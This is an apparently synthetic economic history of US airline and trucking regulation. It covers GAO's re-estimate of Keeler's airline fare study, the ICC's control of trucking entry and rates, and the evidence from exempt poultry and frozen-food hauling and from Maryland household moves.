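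Keeler could also answer the weather objection, because he started from the trunks' costs, which already included flying through northern winters. He tested the model by predicting fares on the California routes, and his predictions were close to the actual fares. This supports his cost equations, but it is weaker evidence that airlines elsewhere would behave like PSA, because he had assumed PSA's seating in the model.

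### GAO checks the estimate

GAO examined Keeler's study at the request of a Senate subcommittee chairman. It reproduced his results from his data, then changed the parts of the calculation it found doubtful and extended the work to 110 city pairs and the years 1969 to 1974. It asked the Board, two government departments and several economists, including Keeler and Jordan, to criticise a draft.

Several of the changes favoured the airlines. GAO replaced most of Keeler's cost equations with the Board's own, restored first class after the Board objected to leaving it out, and reduced the published fares to allow for discounts. It also assumed that airlines would keep using each class of aircraft over the same mix of distances. One change went against the airlines, as GAO used a return of 10.5 percent because it could not reproduce Keeler's 12 percent from the tax data.

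To estimate a national figure, GAO sorted routes by distance and traffic, estimated fares for 48 representative city pairs, and multiplied by the number of passengers on each type of route. It concluded that actual fares had been 22 to 52 percent above what efficient airlines would have needed to charge, depending on the year. At those lower fares, the passengers who flew would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, when the trunk airlines' domestic passenger revenue was $5.4 billion to $8.5 billion.

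GAO then varied its main assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Annual saving, 1969–74 | Actual fares above estimated fares |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4–1.8 billion | 22–52% |
| Seating as on the trunks | $0.5–1.5 billion | 6–39% |
| Seating at the manufacturers' maximum | $1.7–2.1 billion | 31–61% |
| Load factor as on the trunks (52–59%) | $1.1–1.5 billion | 19–39% |
| Load factor of 72%, as on PSA in 1960–65 | $1.9–2.4 billion | 39–72% |
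| Return of 18% before tax | $1.0–1.5 billion | 13–40% |
| Aircraft flown as few hours as in the trunks' worst year | $1.3–1.7 billion | 20–48% |

Changing the seating assumption lowers the estimate most, as it did in Kennedy's example. The assumed return on capital also affects it, and the economist George Douglas agreed with the Board that 10.5 percent was too low for such a risky industry. Some gap remains in every row, but GAO changed only one assumption at a time. Trunk seating combined with an 18 percent return would probably have removed the gap in 1974, the year it was smallest. The estimate therefore depends on whether passengers on other routes would accept PSA's seating for a lower fare, as Californians had.

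The estimate was probably too low in one respect, because the Board's cost equations exaggerated the cost of short flights. Keeler pointed out that PSA was making a profit at fares below the minimum GAO had calculated. GAO estimated that a better model of short routes would have raised the annual saving to between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion.

The gap narrowed from 52 percent in 1969 to 22 percent in 1974. GAO partly credited the Board, which had begun to set fares as if airlines used their planes more efficiently than they did. The fuel crisis probably also helped in 1974, when airlines adjusted their operations and, by Jordan's figures, the trunks' load factor rose from 52.4 to 55 percent.

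Lower fares would also have brought in more passengers. GAO assumed that a fare cut of 1 percent would increase travel by 1.3 percent. On that assumption, airlines would have taken in $6.1 billion at the lower fares in 1969 instead of $5.4 billion. The 1.3 percent figure is uncertain, because the estimates available to GAO ran from 0.5 to 4 percent.

### Routes that were not like California

The economist George Eads told GAO that it was a mistake to add up routes as though each were independent. An airline may keep a half-empty flight because its passengers go on to fill another. Casey gave the forum the example of American, which carried people from San Diego to Los Angeles for about $12, less than the full cost, because many of them then flew with it to Chicago or New York.

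This limits the comparison, since PSA had no network beyond California and could not sell joint tickets with airlines that did. Its costs were low partly because it did not offer what American offered. However, American chose to lose money on the short flight because it gained more on the long one, and an airline free of the Board could do the same. GAO accepted that its national total was only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

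Keeler doubted that airlines could fill 60 percent of their seats on quieter routes, so his figures for the original 30 busy routes are more reliable than the national total. Colodny made a similar point at the forum, saying that only 32 city pairs in the country had more than 1,000 passengers a day and that only those could produce a large increase in traffic when fares fell sharply.

Muse's experience in Texas suggests that the number was higher. After Southwest started flying to the Rio Grande Valley, on the Mexican border, traffic there grew from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976, although people had told Muse that low fares would work only on big routes such as Dallas–Houston. In June 1977, three more Texas cities that Southwest had just begun to serve had 47 percent more passengers on average than a year earlier. A route can have few passengers because its fares are high,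 so counting them can understate how many a cheaper airline could carry. But these were fast-growing places in one state, so they are weak evidence about a town with five passengers a day.

### Where the extra money went

Airlines were not very profitable, though they should have been if fares were a third or more too high. John Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, told the forum that the industry had only once in 25 years earned the 12 percent return the Board allowed. He had found the figure in American Airlines' in-flight magazine.

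By the mid-1970s the Board set fares by a formula. In outline, it took the industry's costs for a trip of a given distance, spread them over a standard share of filled seats, and allowed a 12 percent return after tax. Busy and quiet routes of the same length therefore had similar fares, even though a seat on a busy route usually cost less to provide. Airlines on the same route generally charged the same fare. The Board could suspend a lower fare, and the airlines already on the route had little desire to propose one.

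Airlines charging the formula fare could still compete by adding flights. For example, on a hypothetical route, two airlines carry 480 passengers a day between them. Each flight costs $3,000 and the fare is $50, so a flight breaks even with 60 passengers. With six flights a day, each flight carries 80 passengers and makes a profit of $1,000. Either airline can win passengers from the other by adding a flight at a convenient hour, and the other has to respond. Once there are eight flights, each carries 60 passengers and neither airline makes a profit.

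Six flights could have covered their costs at a fare of $37.50. Each passenger therefore pays an extra $12.50 to have a choice of eight departures instead of six. Some would gladly pay it, but the others have no cheaper flight to choose.

In his paper on the industry's finances, Levine described how this could push fares up further. The airlines with the lowest costs could afford the most flights and the roomiest cabins. Weaker airlines lost money matching them and asked the Board for higher fares. When the Board agreed, the stronger airlines could afford still more flights. The cycle stopped only when another increase would have driven away too many passengers, or when business conditions improved. The Board later tried to break this cycle by using a standard load factor, so that passengers would not pay for seats it thought the airlines should have filled.

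The official load factor understated the waste because the airlines had also removed seats from their planes. Levine recalculated it for the year to August 1975 using the number of seats he thought each plane would normally hold without regulation. The trunk airlines had reported that 53 percent of their seats were full, but by his measure the figure was 39 percent.

Airlines also bought faster planes than they would have if they had competed on price. The Douglas DC-7 cost 10 to 20 percent more to run than its predecessor, the DC-6B, and Levine thought its only advantage was that it could cross the country nonstop. Jets arrived around 1960 and offered better service at lower cost, but Robson said normal fares barely fell because the airlines spent the savings on too many flights.

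Some of the rent went to employees. A union could ask a trunk for higher wages without fearing that a new airline with lower-paid staff would take the route, and the trunk could seek a higher fare to cover the increase. According to Jordan, labour made up 45.7 percent of the trunks' operating expenses in 1973, compared with under 30 percent at Air California and Southwest in 1974. The gap suggests that trunk employees shared in the rent, but it reflects both higher pay and lower output per worker, and Muse's wage figures suggest that output accounts for more of it.

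Extra flights and empty seats let travellers leave closer to the time they wanted, book at the last minute and have more room on board. Douglas and the Board both pointed out that GAO did not subtract the value of these benefits from its estimated savings of $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion, so the true gain to passengers would have been smaller. In their 1974 book *Economic Regulation and Domestic Air Transport*, Douglas and James Miller had weighed the convenience of more flights against the cost of providing them. Douglas told GAO that his research put the efficient load factor at around 60 percent for the system as a whole. That is well below what PSA achieved, so he thought some empty seats were worth having, though fewer than the trunks were flying.

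Levine's evidence about what passengers wanted came from charter flights to Europe. People joined bird-watching societies to qualify for them and put up with awkward airports at both ends, even though ordinary scheduled flights were available. Holidaymakers were the most likely to accept such inconvenience for a lower fare. Business travellers might well have preferred a half-empty plane at a higher fare, particularly since their employers paid. But 46 percent of passengers on Southwest, a low-fare airline, were travelling on business.

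### Entry or fares

The intrastate airlines escaped the Board's control of both entry and fares, and it matters for any later licensing scheme which of the two kept fares high on regulated routes. Robson blamed the lack of new competitors. If two companies are the only ones on a route and no one else can enter without "going through agonies at the CAB", he said, neither has a reason to start a price war.

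The evidence from California partly supports him. Before 1965 the state regulated fares but left entry open, and fares stayed low. There is similar evidence from a route inside the federal system. In 1956 the Board gave Trans-Caribbean Airways, a former cargo airline, a permanent passenger licence between New York and San Juan in Puerto Rico. Levine reported that fares on the route immediately fell by half, although the Board still controlled them. One route is weak evidence, however, and the lower fares needed the Board's approval. Without it, a newcomer could have competed only by adding still more flights.

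### Did busy routes pay for small towns?

The airlines defended high fares mainly by arguing that profits from busy routes paid for service to small towns, an arrangement called cross-subsidy. If so, lower fares on the busy routes would have ended service to those towns.

Colodny argued that fares based on distance alone made some cross-subsidy unavoidable. GAO's estimates for 1969 partly support him. The coach fare was 67 percent above the estimated cost between Los Angeles and New York, but 14 percent below it between Hartford and New York and 10 percent below it between Cleveland and Detroit. However, those two short routes connected sizeable cities. On the 145 miles between Kansas City and Springfield, Missouri, a much smaller place, passengers paid 11 percent more than the estimated cost. Since GAO's model overstated the cost of short flights, even the two fares below estimated cost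 may have covered the cost of efficient service.

Kennedy said his committee had asked airlines which routes subsidized which others and got no credible answer. Analysts and investigators then went through several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy.

Levine looked at what the trunks did from about the mid-1960s, when the Board let them drop almost any city they wanted. They dropped some at first, such as Joplin, Missouri, and then largely stopped, which suggests that the remaining cities earned more than they added to costs. United even fought to keep its flights to smaller cities in Oregon and California when the Board suggested giving them to another airline. Levine did find exceptions in Elko and Ely, Nevada, which he thought United still served because a Nevada senator chaired the aviation subcommittee.

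By then commuter airlines, which the Board did not control, were providing most of the service to small towns without a subsidy. Levine suggested that the government pay a company to fly twice a day to any town that could not support even a commuter airline. Kennedy put federal subsidies to airlines at about $74 million over the previous year, roughly a nineteenth of GAO's lowest estimate of what passengers were overpaying.

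## What a trucker needed from the Interstate Commerce Commission

A trucker's certificate or permit, known as an operating right, stated which goods the holder could carry and between which places. The holder usually needed further approval from the Interstate Commerce Commission to carry a new product or serve another town. The Commission therefore made thousands of entry decisions a year. *Convenience and Necessity* (Chandler, 1967) reports that it closed 6,767 trucking and bus applications in the year to June 1966. Chandler chaired one of the staff boards that decided them.

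### Proving the past

The first applicants were firms already operating in 1935. Their grandfather rights exempted them from the need test, but they still had to prove what they had carried and where. According to Nelson, the Commission read this requirement strictly, so every part of the business had to have been real, conducted in good faith and continuous from the 1935 cut-off until the Commission decided the case. It decided most of the 90,000 applications in 1941 or later. A trucker who hauled furniture and canned goods in 1935, and lost the canned-goods customer in 1938, could lose the right to carry canned goods for anyone.

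The Commission also refused rights for goods that a trucker had carried only occasionally or in small amounts. In 1942 the Supreme Court told it not to break up a carrier's business product by product, but Nelson found that it continued much as before. It was partly trying to stop applicants from inventing past business, and its caseload was easier to manage if they had to prove their claims.

A federal research board sampled a tenth of the regulated intercity truckers and examined their operating rights as of 1942. It found that 62 percent could carry only specified goods. Of these, excluding truckers with specialised equipment, about 40 percent could carry just one product or class of products. Some of these limits only confirmed what a trucker had chosen to specialise in, but they also prevented it from carrying other goods later. The limits affected later applicants too. GAO (1978), a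 staff study of trucking regulation, pointed out that a trucker with a narrow grandfather certificate would usually protest if someone else asked for a broader one.

### From filing to decision

By 1967 an applicant paid a $200 fee and filed a form naming the goods it would carry and the places it would serve, with sworn statements from customers who were prepared to testify. According to Chandler, the customers had to specify what they shipped, between which points, how much freight they would give the applicant, which carriers they already used and what was wrong with them. The Commission published a notice of the application, and existing carriers had 30 days to protest. If none did, the applicant sent in written evidence and almost always won. In January 1967 the staff board that handled most uncontested cases granted 194 applications and denied four.

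If an existing trucker protested, the applicant generally had to show that the existing trucker had been given a chance at the traffic and had fallen short. The rule went back to a 1936 case, C. & D. Oil, in which the Commission said existing truckers should normally have the right to all traffic they could handle "adequately, efficiently, and economically". One carrier was already doing the work in that case, and the Commission said other existing truckers could take over if its service proved unsatisfactory, so a newcomer had to wait behind even truckers who had never served the customer.

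The rule that lower rates did not count came from a 1937 case, Wellspeak. Applicants instead had to show that existing carriers physically could not provide the service. Nelson thought this could be extremely difficult where several carriers already operated, even if shippers strongly supported the application. The truckers protesting an application had an easier task, because the Commission sometimes accepted without evidence their claim that their service was satisfactory, and it rarely investigated how efficient they were.

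Railroads could protest as well. In principle, good rail service was not enough to keep a trucker out, because the Commission held that shippers were entitled to both rail and truck service. It still refused one trucker because of good rail service. In 1957 the Supreme Court overturned that decision because the Commission had not given enough weight to the advantages of trucks, including their lower cost.

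The Commission protected existing truckers most strongly in 1959, when it presumed that a newcomer would harm them by taking "potential" traffic, even traffic they had never carried. The Supreme Court rejected that decision in 1961. Chandler thought the Commission then began paying more attention to what shippers wanted. For example, it granted one application because the applicant had more modern equipment, and another because the protester had shown no past interest in the traffic.

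The cost of applying varied widely. In the 1950s Bee Line Express, a small Alabama carrier, spent about $1,500 on an application to serve two small towns, Albertville and Boaz, and won only Albertville. Shipley Transfer of Baltimore spent $9,000 on lawyers to get authority to haul liquid latex, but did not get satisfactory grants despite strong support from shippers. By the late 1970s legal fees for an application for permanent authority were often at least $10,000. The wait also grew. Chandler reported an average of 7.2 months for the Commission's formal cases in the mid-1960s, but in fiscal 1976 a trucking application decided on written evidence took a year on average. One that went to a hearing took 14 months, or 23 if someone appealed.

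### Temporary authority

Few shippers would wait a year for a truck, so most applicants also asked for temporary authority, which the Commission could grant for up to 180 days and extend while it considered the permanent application. Getting temporary authority took about two months. It let a small trucker earn money while waiting, but did not guarantee a permanent certificate. In *Mobile Home Express, Ltd. v. United States*, the company had received temporary authority to haul trailers in 1969, but the Commission refused it permanent authority in 1971.

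The legal test was an "immediate and urgent need" that existing carriers could not meet. Existing truckers protested these applications too. When Transamerican asked in 1967 to extend its service into the Carolinas and Georgia, more than forty of them objected and the Commission denied the request, according to *Bell Lines, Inc. v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 1969).

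In February 1978, GAO's *New Interstate Truckers Should Be Granted Temporary Operating Authority More Readily* examined what happened to applicants the Commission refused. The Commission had denied about 1,200, or 31 percent, of the applications for temporary authority filed in 1976. GAO read 217 of the denied applications, chose 51 whose denial seemed likely to have caused serious problems, and contacted the truckers and shippers.

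In one case, two fertiliser shippers wanted to deliver directly to farms in neighbouring states. The two authorised truckers were not hauling any fertiliser, and one shipper said they charged more than twice as much per mile as truckers did for similar trips within the state. A local trucker offered to haul it at the lower rate, but the authorised truckers protested that they should have the first chance, and the Commission refused him. One shipper then bought his own trucks but could not get enough, and lost $150,000 in orders over three months. In another case, the Commission found no urgent need for a trucker's service, even though 92 shippers in small western towns supported the application and the Commission's local supervisor recommended granting it.

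GAO heard from shippers, truckers and officials about a "protest game", in which some truckers objected to every application that touched their territory, whether or not they wanted the business. In 22 of the 51 cases, the protesting truckers did not address the shipper's particular needs or complaints. The outcome could also depend on which official handled the application. At each of three field offices, GAO asked two officials whether a shipper's wish to stop running its own trucks could justify temporary authority, and each time one said yes and the other no.

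GAO concluded that the process often perpetuated poor service and overprotected existing truckers. It asked Congress to let the Commission admit more newcomers to carry freight that was new or that regulated truckers had not been carrying, since existing truckers would lose no business they already had. The Commission accepted the specific recommendations but called the sample "quite suspect", because GAO had chosen only denied applications and interviewed only the losing side. GAO agreed that its cases might not be representative. They are good evidence that the test could fail shippers badly, but they don't reliably show how often that happened.

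### Why most applications succeeded

The Commission's strongest reply to its critics was that it granted most of what truckers asked for. The grant rate depends on what one counts, and the last two rows of this table count the same year's decisions in different ways.

| Period | Applications counted | Share granted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 and 1953 samples | All, including withdrawn and dismissed | 46.8% | Nelson |
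| Fiscal 1957–66 | Excluding those withdrawn | 74–85% a year, in full or in part | Chandler |
| Fiscal 1977, permanent authority | Excluding withdrawn and dismissed | 87%, in full or in part | Commission figures in GAO |
| Fiscal 1977, permanent authority | All | 77%, in full or in part | Commission figures in GAO |

Even the higher figures are compatible with tight control. Bee Line's application would count as granted in part. Applicants also narrowed their own requests. Suppose a trucker asks to carry all building materials from Ohio to six states, and four competitors protest. He reduces the request to roof tiles from one factory to two states, the competitors withdraw, and the Commission grants everything he is still asking for. Chandler described such settlements as common and thought they were sensible, because many applicants had asked for more than their customers' evidence could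 support. That may often have been true, but the applicant's competitors still had a say in how large his business could be.

Other truckers never applied. GAO found that some gave up on permanent authority after losing a temporary case because they assumed they would lose again. The Commission said that many potential applications for temporary authority never reached it because its staff found an existing carrier to do the work. Finding one may have helped the shipper, but it kept the newcomer out without adding to the number of denials.

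Most successful applicants were probably not newcomers. The Commission granted 6,038 permanent applications in fiscal 1977, but its chairman, George Stafford, had said in 1975 that more than 500 new carriers entered the industry each year. The number of regulated truckers fell from about 26,000 in 1939 to under 17,000 in 1977, although their intercity traffic had grown fivefold by 1959. Mergers and closures account for much of the fall, but trucking was cheap to enter, so one would expect newcomers to replace the firms that left.

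### Detours and empty trucks

When a trucker combined two operating rights, the Commission usually required it to drive through a point that both covered, called a gateway. Maryland Transportation Company had to go through Frederick, Maryland, which added 53.4 miles and $29.93 to each one-way trip. It carried 732 truckloads between September 1957 and February 1958, so if all of them took the detour, the company drove about 39,000 extra miles at a cost of nearly $22,000. The Commission refused to let it take the direct route. Pacific Eastern Refrigerated Lines had to go through Rapid City, South Dakota, on its way from the Midwest to the Pacific coast, which added between 35 and 470 miles a trip.

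The Commission later handled almost 600 applications to remove such detours, but an applicant could still fail for lack of past business. In *Chem-Haulers Inc v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, a trucker asked for thirteen direct routes. For ten of them, it could show only that it had looked for customers on the roundabout route and found none, and the Commission denied all ten. A long detour makes customers harder to find, so the restriction could help prevent the trucker from gathering the evidence needed to remove it.

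Some ICC certificates let a trucker drive through towns but not stop for freight. In the 1942 sample, 70 percent of truckers with regular routes lacked full rights to serve the places along them. State regulators imposed similar limits. Estes' *Life Before Deregulation*, a trucking company's account of its own history, describes a Virginia certificate that let the company drive north to Arlington but not pick up or deliver anything between Fredericksburg and Arlington.

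Limits on which goods a trucker could carry led to disputes over packaging. "Heavy haulers" had certificates to carry goods that needed special equipment because of their size or weight. Some shippers began to bundle smaller goods into packages too heavy to load by hand, and the heavy haulers wanted to carry these too. The Commission allowed this if the goods needed bundling for protection, as thin metal sheets did, but not if the shipper was only saving labour. In *Pittsburgh & New England Trucking Co. v. United States* (1972), a federal court in Pennsylvania called the ruling's effect "plainly anti-competitive" but upheld it because Congress had left the Commission to decide how much competition the public needed.

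About a third of the truckers in the 1942 sample had limits on what they could bring back, and almost a tenth could carry nothing for hire on the return trip. Companies that delivered their own goods in their own trucks generally could not get a permit to carry someone else's on the way home, because the Commission thought this might take business from common carriers. One study that Nelson cites found that returning empty nearly doubles the cost of moving a ton of freight one mile.

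It is hard to say how many empty miles the rules caused. In a 1976 survey, the Commission found that trucks operating under its authority ran empty for 16.2 percent of their miles, compared with 27.3 percent for companies' own trucks, but the regulated truckers had the advantage of being allowed to carry other people's freight both ways. Another study for the Commission attributed many of the empty miles to uneven traffic between regions and to equipment that suited only one kind of load. When a Senate committee asked the Commission in 1955 how its restrictions affected efficiency and rates, it replied that it had no figures. GAO (1977) found that the Commission still lacked information on how much more fuel truckers could save, and asked Congress to decide how far saving fuel should take priority over protecting truckers.

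### Joint pricing

Truckers had to file their rates with the Commission. Within a few months of the 1935 law, they had formed more than 25 rate bureaus, groups of carriers that set rates jointly and published them for their members. In most industries, competitors who set prices jointly would break antitrust law. The Justice Department began to challenge the bureaus in the 1940s, so in June 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, which gave them antitrust immunity if the Commission approved their agreements. The agreements had to leave each member free to set its own rate.

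Companies that agree to charge high prices can be undercut by newcomers or by one another. Entry control kept out most newcomers. A trucker in the agreement could file a lower rate, but other truckers could protest it and the Commission could suspend it. Carriers protested 227 rate cuts in 1946 and 4,712 in 1962. By then the Commission was suspending almost half of the rate changes that drew protests. A study of its formal decisions in 1955 found that it rejected about 71 percent of the suspended cuts. Nelson notes that the Commission acknowledged it could not regulate minimum rates without limiting entry. Without those limits, new truckers could have kept arriving to compete for any traffic with a protected price.

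Some routes had few competitors. In 1963 only two large carriers of general freight could take a load from Los Angeles to New York without handing it to another company. But 25 to 39 truckers ran daily between Chicago and each of several nearby cities. That many competitors would normally find it difficult to sustain an agreement on prices. Rate bureaus and the Commission's power to suspend rates made this easier.

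Daniel O'Neal, the Commission's chairman in 1977, said that bureaus did not completely control rates and that some competed with each other. After a two-year investigation, the Commission had also banned bureaus from protesting their own members' independent rates. The ban suggests that members had not been as free to cut prices as the 1948 law intended.

### The Commission's defence

Chandler's main argument was about small shippers. A large manufacturer could bargain with truckers or buy its own trucks, but a shop that sent three boxes a week could do neither. He thought a big trucking company would take this unprofitable freight only if it feared losing a valuable operating right. He could point to St. Joseph, Missouri, and Garden City, Kansas, which had stood to lose much of their trucking service until the Commission ordered carriers to resume it. He also argued that small truckers gained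 most from entry control, since losing one or two customers to a newcomer could ruin them.

Stafford argued for stability. He repeated the old warning about destructive competition and added that once it had eliminated enough truckers, the survivors would charge more for worse service. The Commission also remembered finding thousands of poorly trained truckers working long hours in the early 1930s. Some had unsafe equipment, and many didn't know their own costs.

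Keeping out unsafe and insolvent truckers is the weakest of these reasons for a need test because, as Nelson pointed out, separate safety and financial standards could do that. Stability is a better reason, since a bankrupt trucker can leave its customers stranded. But Nelson found little evidence that large trucking companies had lower costs than small ones, except where they filled their trucks better, so it is not clear why a few survivors could have kept new competitors out without the Commission's help.

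The argument about small shippers is the hardest to settle. In December 1976 GAO reported that even under regulation, small shippers sometimes had trouble getting service, especially if they shipped only occasionally or were in remote areas, because some truckers believed that small loads did not cover their costs. The duty to serve everyone was therefore less reliable in practice than Chandler suggested, though this does not show that small shippers would have done better without entry control. GAO's staff study in June 1978 found little quantitative evidence for either side's predictions about small towns.

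## What trucking entry control cost: exempt poultry and the price of operating rights

The Interstate Commerce Commission had no figures on how its restrictions affected trucking rates, but two other sources give partial evidence. Between 1953 and 1956, federal courts exempted several foods from the Commission's control, which let the Department of Agriculture compare what shippers paid before and after. Truckers also bought operating rights from one another, and the prices suggest how much extra income they expected the rights to bring.

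### How a dressed chicken became a farm product

The exemption for farm goods came from the House of Representatives. According to Linnenberg's *The Agricultural Exemptions in Interstate Trucking*, the Senate passed the 1935 trucking bill without one, although farm organisations warned that the law would raise rates and squeeze out small truckers. A House committee then exempted trucks carrying "unprocessed agricultural products". Some members worried that ginned cotton and pasteurised milk might count as processed, so the House changed the wording to agricultural commodities, "not including manufactured products thereof", but did not define where farming ended and manufacturing began.

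The Commission read the exemption narrowly. In 1937 it ruled that a truck that carried any other freight for hire lost the exemption, even on trips with only farm goods. It later ruled that vegetables lost the exemption once they were washed and bagged in cellophane. Courts rejected the rule about trucks, and the Commission abandoned its ruling on vegetables in 1951. But it still held that killing and plucking a chicken turned it into a manufactured product.

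Allen E. Kroblin's company was hauling dressed poultry out of Iowa in ten or twelve trucks without a certificate, and the Commission sued to stop it. In *Interstate Commerce Com'n v. Allen E. Kroblin, Inc* (1953), a federal court in Iowa ruled for the company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit agreed in 1954, remarking that under the Commission's view a chicken became a manufactured product "whenever its head has been cut off". In April 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *East Texas Motor Freight Lines v. Frozen Food Express* that fresh and frozen dressed poultry were exempt, because a killed and dressed chicken "is still a chicken". Four of the nine justices dissented and would have deferred to the Commission, which had treated dressed poultry like meat for more than 15 years. In May a court in Washington state also exempted frozen fruit and vegetables, and the Supreme Court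 upheld that decision in November.

The rulings come close to an experiment because the judges exempted poultry based on the meaning of "manufactured", not because its freight rates looked too high. Truckers who hauled it no longer needed the Commission's permission to enter the business, choose a route or set a rate. They were also exempt from its insurance requirements, but its safety rules still applied.

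### Rates before and after

*Interstate Trucking of Fresh and Frozen Poultry under Agricultural Exemption* (Snitzler and Byrne, 1958), a Department of Agriculture study of the poultry rulings, compared exempt rates in 1956–57 with regulated rates in 1952 for fresh poultry and 1955 for frozen. The exempt rate was lower in more than four-fifths of the comparisons, according to *Economics of Trucking* (Gerald and Byrne, 1977), a guide to the department's research. The economist Thomas Gale Moore gave the average drops in rates in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* (1991).

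The department published a second study, *Interstate Trucking of Frozen Fruits and Vegetables under Agricultural Exemption*, in March 1959. The department's researchers interviewed 107 processors in 23 states, who shipped 63 percent of the industry's output in 1957, and got information from 55 trucking companies. They compared average rates in 1955 and 1957 from 166 shipping points to 12 large markets, giving more weight to routes with more traffic.

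| Goods | Regulated rates | Exempt rates | Comparisons in which the exempt rate was lower | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh poultry | 1952 | 1956–57 | 82% | One-third |
| Frozen poultry | 1955 | 1956–57 | 85% | 36% |
| Frozen fruit and vegetables | 1955 | 1957 | 88% | 19% |

Railroads, which the Commission still controlled, carried frozen fruit and vegetables between the same places. Their rates rose by 6 to 14 percent between July 1955 and July 1957. If truck rates would otherwise have risen as much, the exemption lowered them by 24 to 29 percent. But truckers' costs may not have risen as fast as the railroads' rates, so 19 percent is the safer figure.

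Established truckers carried most of the cheaper freight. Companies with operating rights still hauled 71 percent of the frozen fruit and vegetables that truckers carried between states for hire in 1957, and they could now set their own rates on these goods. Of the 36 that the researchers interviewed, 20 had lost some of this traffic and 11 had gained some. They most often responded to the new competition by cutting rates. Much of the saving therefore came from established truckers charging less than they had two years earlier for the same work.

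The railroads had long fought the farm exemption, but they lost little traffic here. The department estimated that 46 percent of the exempt truckers' tonnage came from growth in shipments, 30 percent from regulated truckers, 20 percent from trucks owned by the buyers of the food, and only 4 percent from railroads. Truck shipments of frozen food over more than 1,500 miles also rose, from 39.5 million to 62.5 million pounds.

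### Service, and the return of control

The processors said that service had improved too. They liked exempt truckers for their low rates and their willingness to take less than a full truckload. Their most frequent complaints about regulated truckers were high rates and refusal to take small loads. This counts against the Commission staff's argument in the 1960s that small shippers depended on regulated truckers' duty to serve everyone. But the processors also said that exempt trucks were sometimes hard to find, and that exempt truckers needed more careful checking before being hired. Regulated truckers carried more cargo insurance and had more trailers with mechanical refrigeration, while exempt truckers had newer equipment.

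The processors had a reason to praise exempt trucking, since the interviews ran from December 1957 to April 1958 and Congress ended the exemption for frozen fruit and vegetables later in 1958. National farm organisations had asked for the study, and the Secretary of Agriculture had supported the truckers in both poultry cases. The Department of Agriculture sent early results to congressional committees in March and April 1958. The rate figures deserve more trust than the opinions because the processors opened their records to the researchers, who microfilmed them.

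About 85 percent of the processors expected a return to full regulation to affect their business, mainly by raising costs, making suitable trucks scarce and ending service to many small buyers. In the Transportation Act of 1958, Congress put frozen fruit and vegetables back under the Commission but left poultry exempt. A follow-up study the department published in 1961 compared exempt rates in August 1958 with regulated rates in October 1960. According to Gerald and Byrne's summary, processors in the central and eastern states reported mostly higher rates. Many in the East, Midwest and South had more trouble finding trucks, especially to new markets, and a few turned to private trucks. Processors in the Far West, who mainly used railroads, generally noticed no change.

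The reversal makes it less likely that better trucks or highways explain the earlier fall in rates, since these would not have got worse in 1958. The reversal is weaker evidence than the original comparison, though, because other prices may have risen over the two years and the follow-up compared different months.

### Return loads, seasons and the choice of goods

A trucker can accept a low rate for a return load when the outbound load covers most of the cost of the round trip. Suppose that a round trip costs $500 and the outbound load pays $400. The trucker makes a profit on the round trip if the return load pays more than $100 plus the cost of loading it, so he may accept $150, although he would lose money carrying $150 loads in both directions. If poultry and peas were often return loads, their rates could not show what other freight would cost without regulation.

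Truckers who specialised in farm goods usually had trouble finding loads for the trip home. The Iowa court explained that farm goods moved mostly from the countryside to the cities, and that nearly everything a trucker could carry home required a certificate. Many truckers got around this by trip leasing, in which the trucker leased his vehicle for the return journey to a company that had a certificate. He or his employee still did the driving, but the company usually paid him only a percentage of what the customer paid. Even so, Walter Miklius found in a 1966 Agriculture Department study that truckers without operating rights had loads both ways on only 37.1 percent of their round trips in 1963, compared with 54.2 percent for regulated truckers. The truckers without operating rights still charged less.

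Other truckers did use farm goods to fill empty trucks. Potter, a marketing specialist at the Agriculture Department, wrote that regulated truckers hauled them to balance their traffic and even out its seasonal swings. A separate survey found 701 companies that carried at least some of their own products and also hauled exempt goods for hire. About four-fifths of their exempt loads were return loads. This was a real saving because the trucks were making the trip anyway, but truckers could not have achieved it on every kind of freight.

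Season affects these rate comparisons less than the timing of shipments suggests. Nearly all of Iowa's dressed poultry moved between September and December, so comparing a busy month with a slack one could mislead. But shippers described exempt poultry rates as quite stable, and in another survey, 95 of 137 truckers who regularly carried exempt goods reported no seasonal change in their rates. The study of frozen fruit and vegetables used averages for whole years, which smooth out seasonal changes.

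The choice of goods is a bigger limitation. A processor can often fill a trailer at one plant and send it to one city. A company that collects a few boxes from each of many shops needs terminals, local drivers and people to sort the freight. No one had tested how exemption would affect that kind of company's rates. The percentages in the table are therefore good evidence about frozen peas, reasonable evidence about other full truckloads, and weak evidence about small shipments of general freight.

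Cooked poultry remained regulated. In 1972 the National Broiler Council, which represented chicken producers, testified that rates for cooked poultry were nearly 50 percent higher than for fresh dressed poultry. The council wanted lower rates, and the two products may not cost the same to carry. But the gap matches the one-third fall in fresh poultry rates, which means the old rates were 50 percent higher than the new ones.

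The Commission's main fear about open entry was that truckers would drive rates below cost and then fail. A survey the department published in 1963 found that more than three-quarters of exempt farm haulers had been in business for at least five years, and four in ten for at least fifteen. This shows that many truckers could stay in business for a long time without protection, but not that failure was rare, because the survey missed those that had already failed. The Commission also said that exempt truckers had a particularly bad safety record. Miklius did not compare accidents, but he found no significant difference in the age or mileage of the two groups' tractors, so worn-out vehicles probably do not explain the low rates.

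### Household moves within Maryland

Breen's *Regulation and Household Moving Costs* compared household moves within Maryland with moves across the state line. Maryland did not regulate moves within the state, while interstate movers set their rates jointly through a rate bureau and filed them with the Commission.

In September 1973 and March 1974, he telephoned movers near Baltimore and Washington, posing as a customer with 7,000 pounds of goods to move 125 miles within Maryland. He described the contents of the same three-bedroom house to each company so that they all priced the same job, and he collected 51 quotations. He took the interstate price from the published rates for the same weight and distance. The table gives his averages for March 1974.

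| Moving from | Within Maryland, all movers | Within Maryland, movers that also worked interstate | Interstate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | $382 | $421 | $533 |
| Washington suburbs | $381 | $468 | $637 |

The interstate rate was 40 to 67 percent higher than the average for all movers. The middle column is the more useful comparison because it shows that the same companies charged less when they had to compete on price. For these companies, the interstate rate was 27 percent higher from Baltimore and 36 percent higher from the Washington suburbs. The highest of the 51 quotations was one dollar below the interstate rate.

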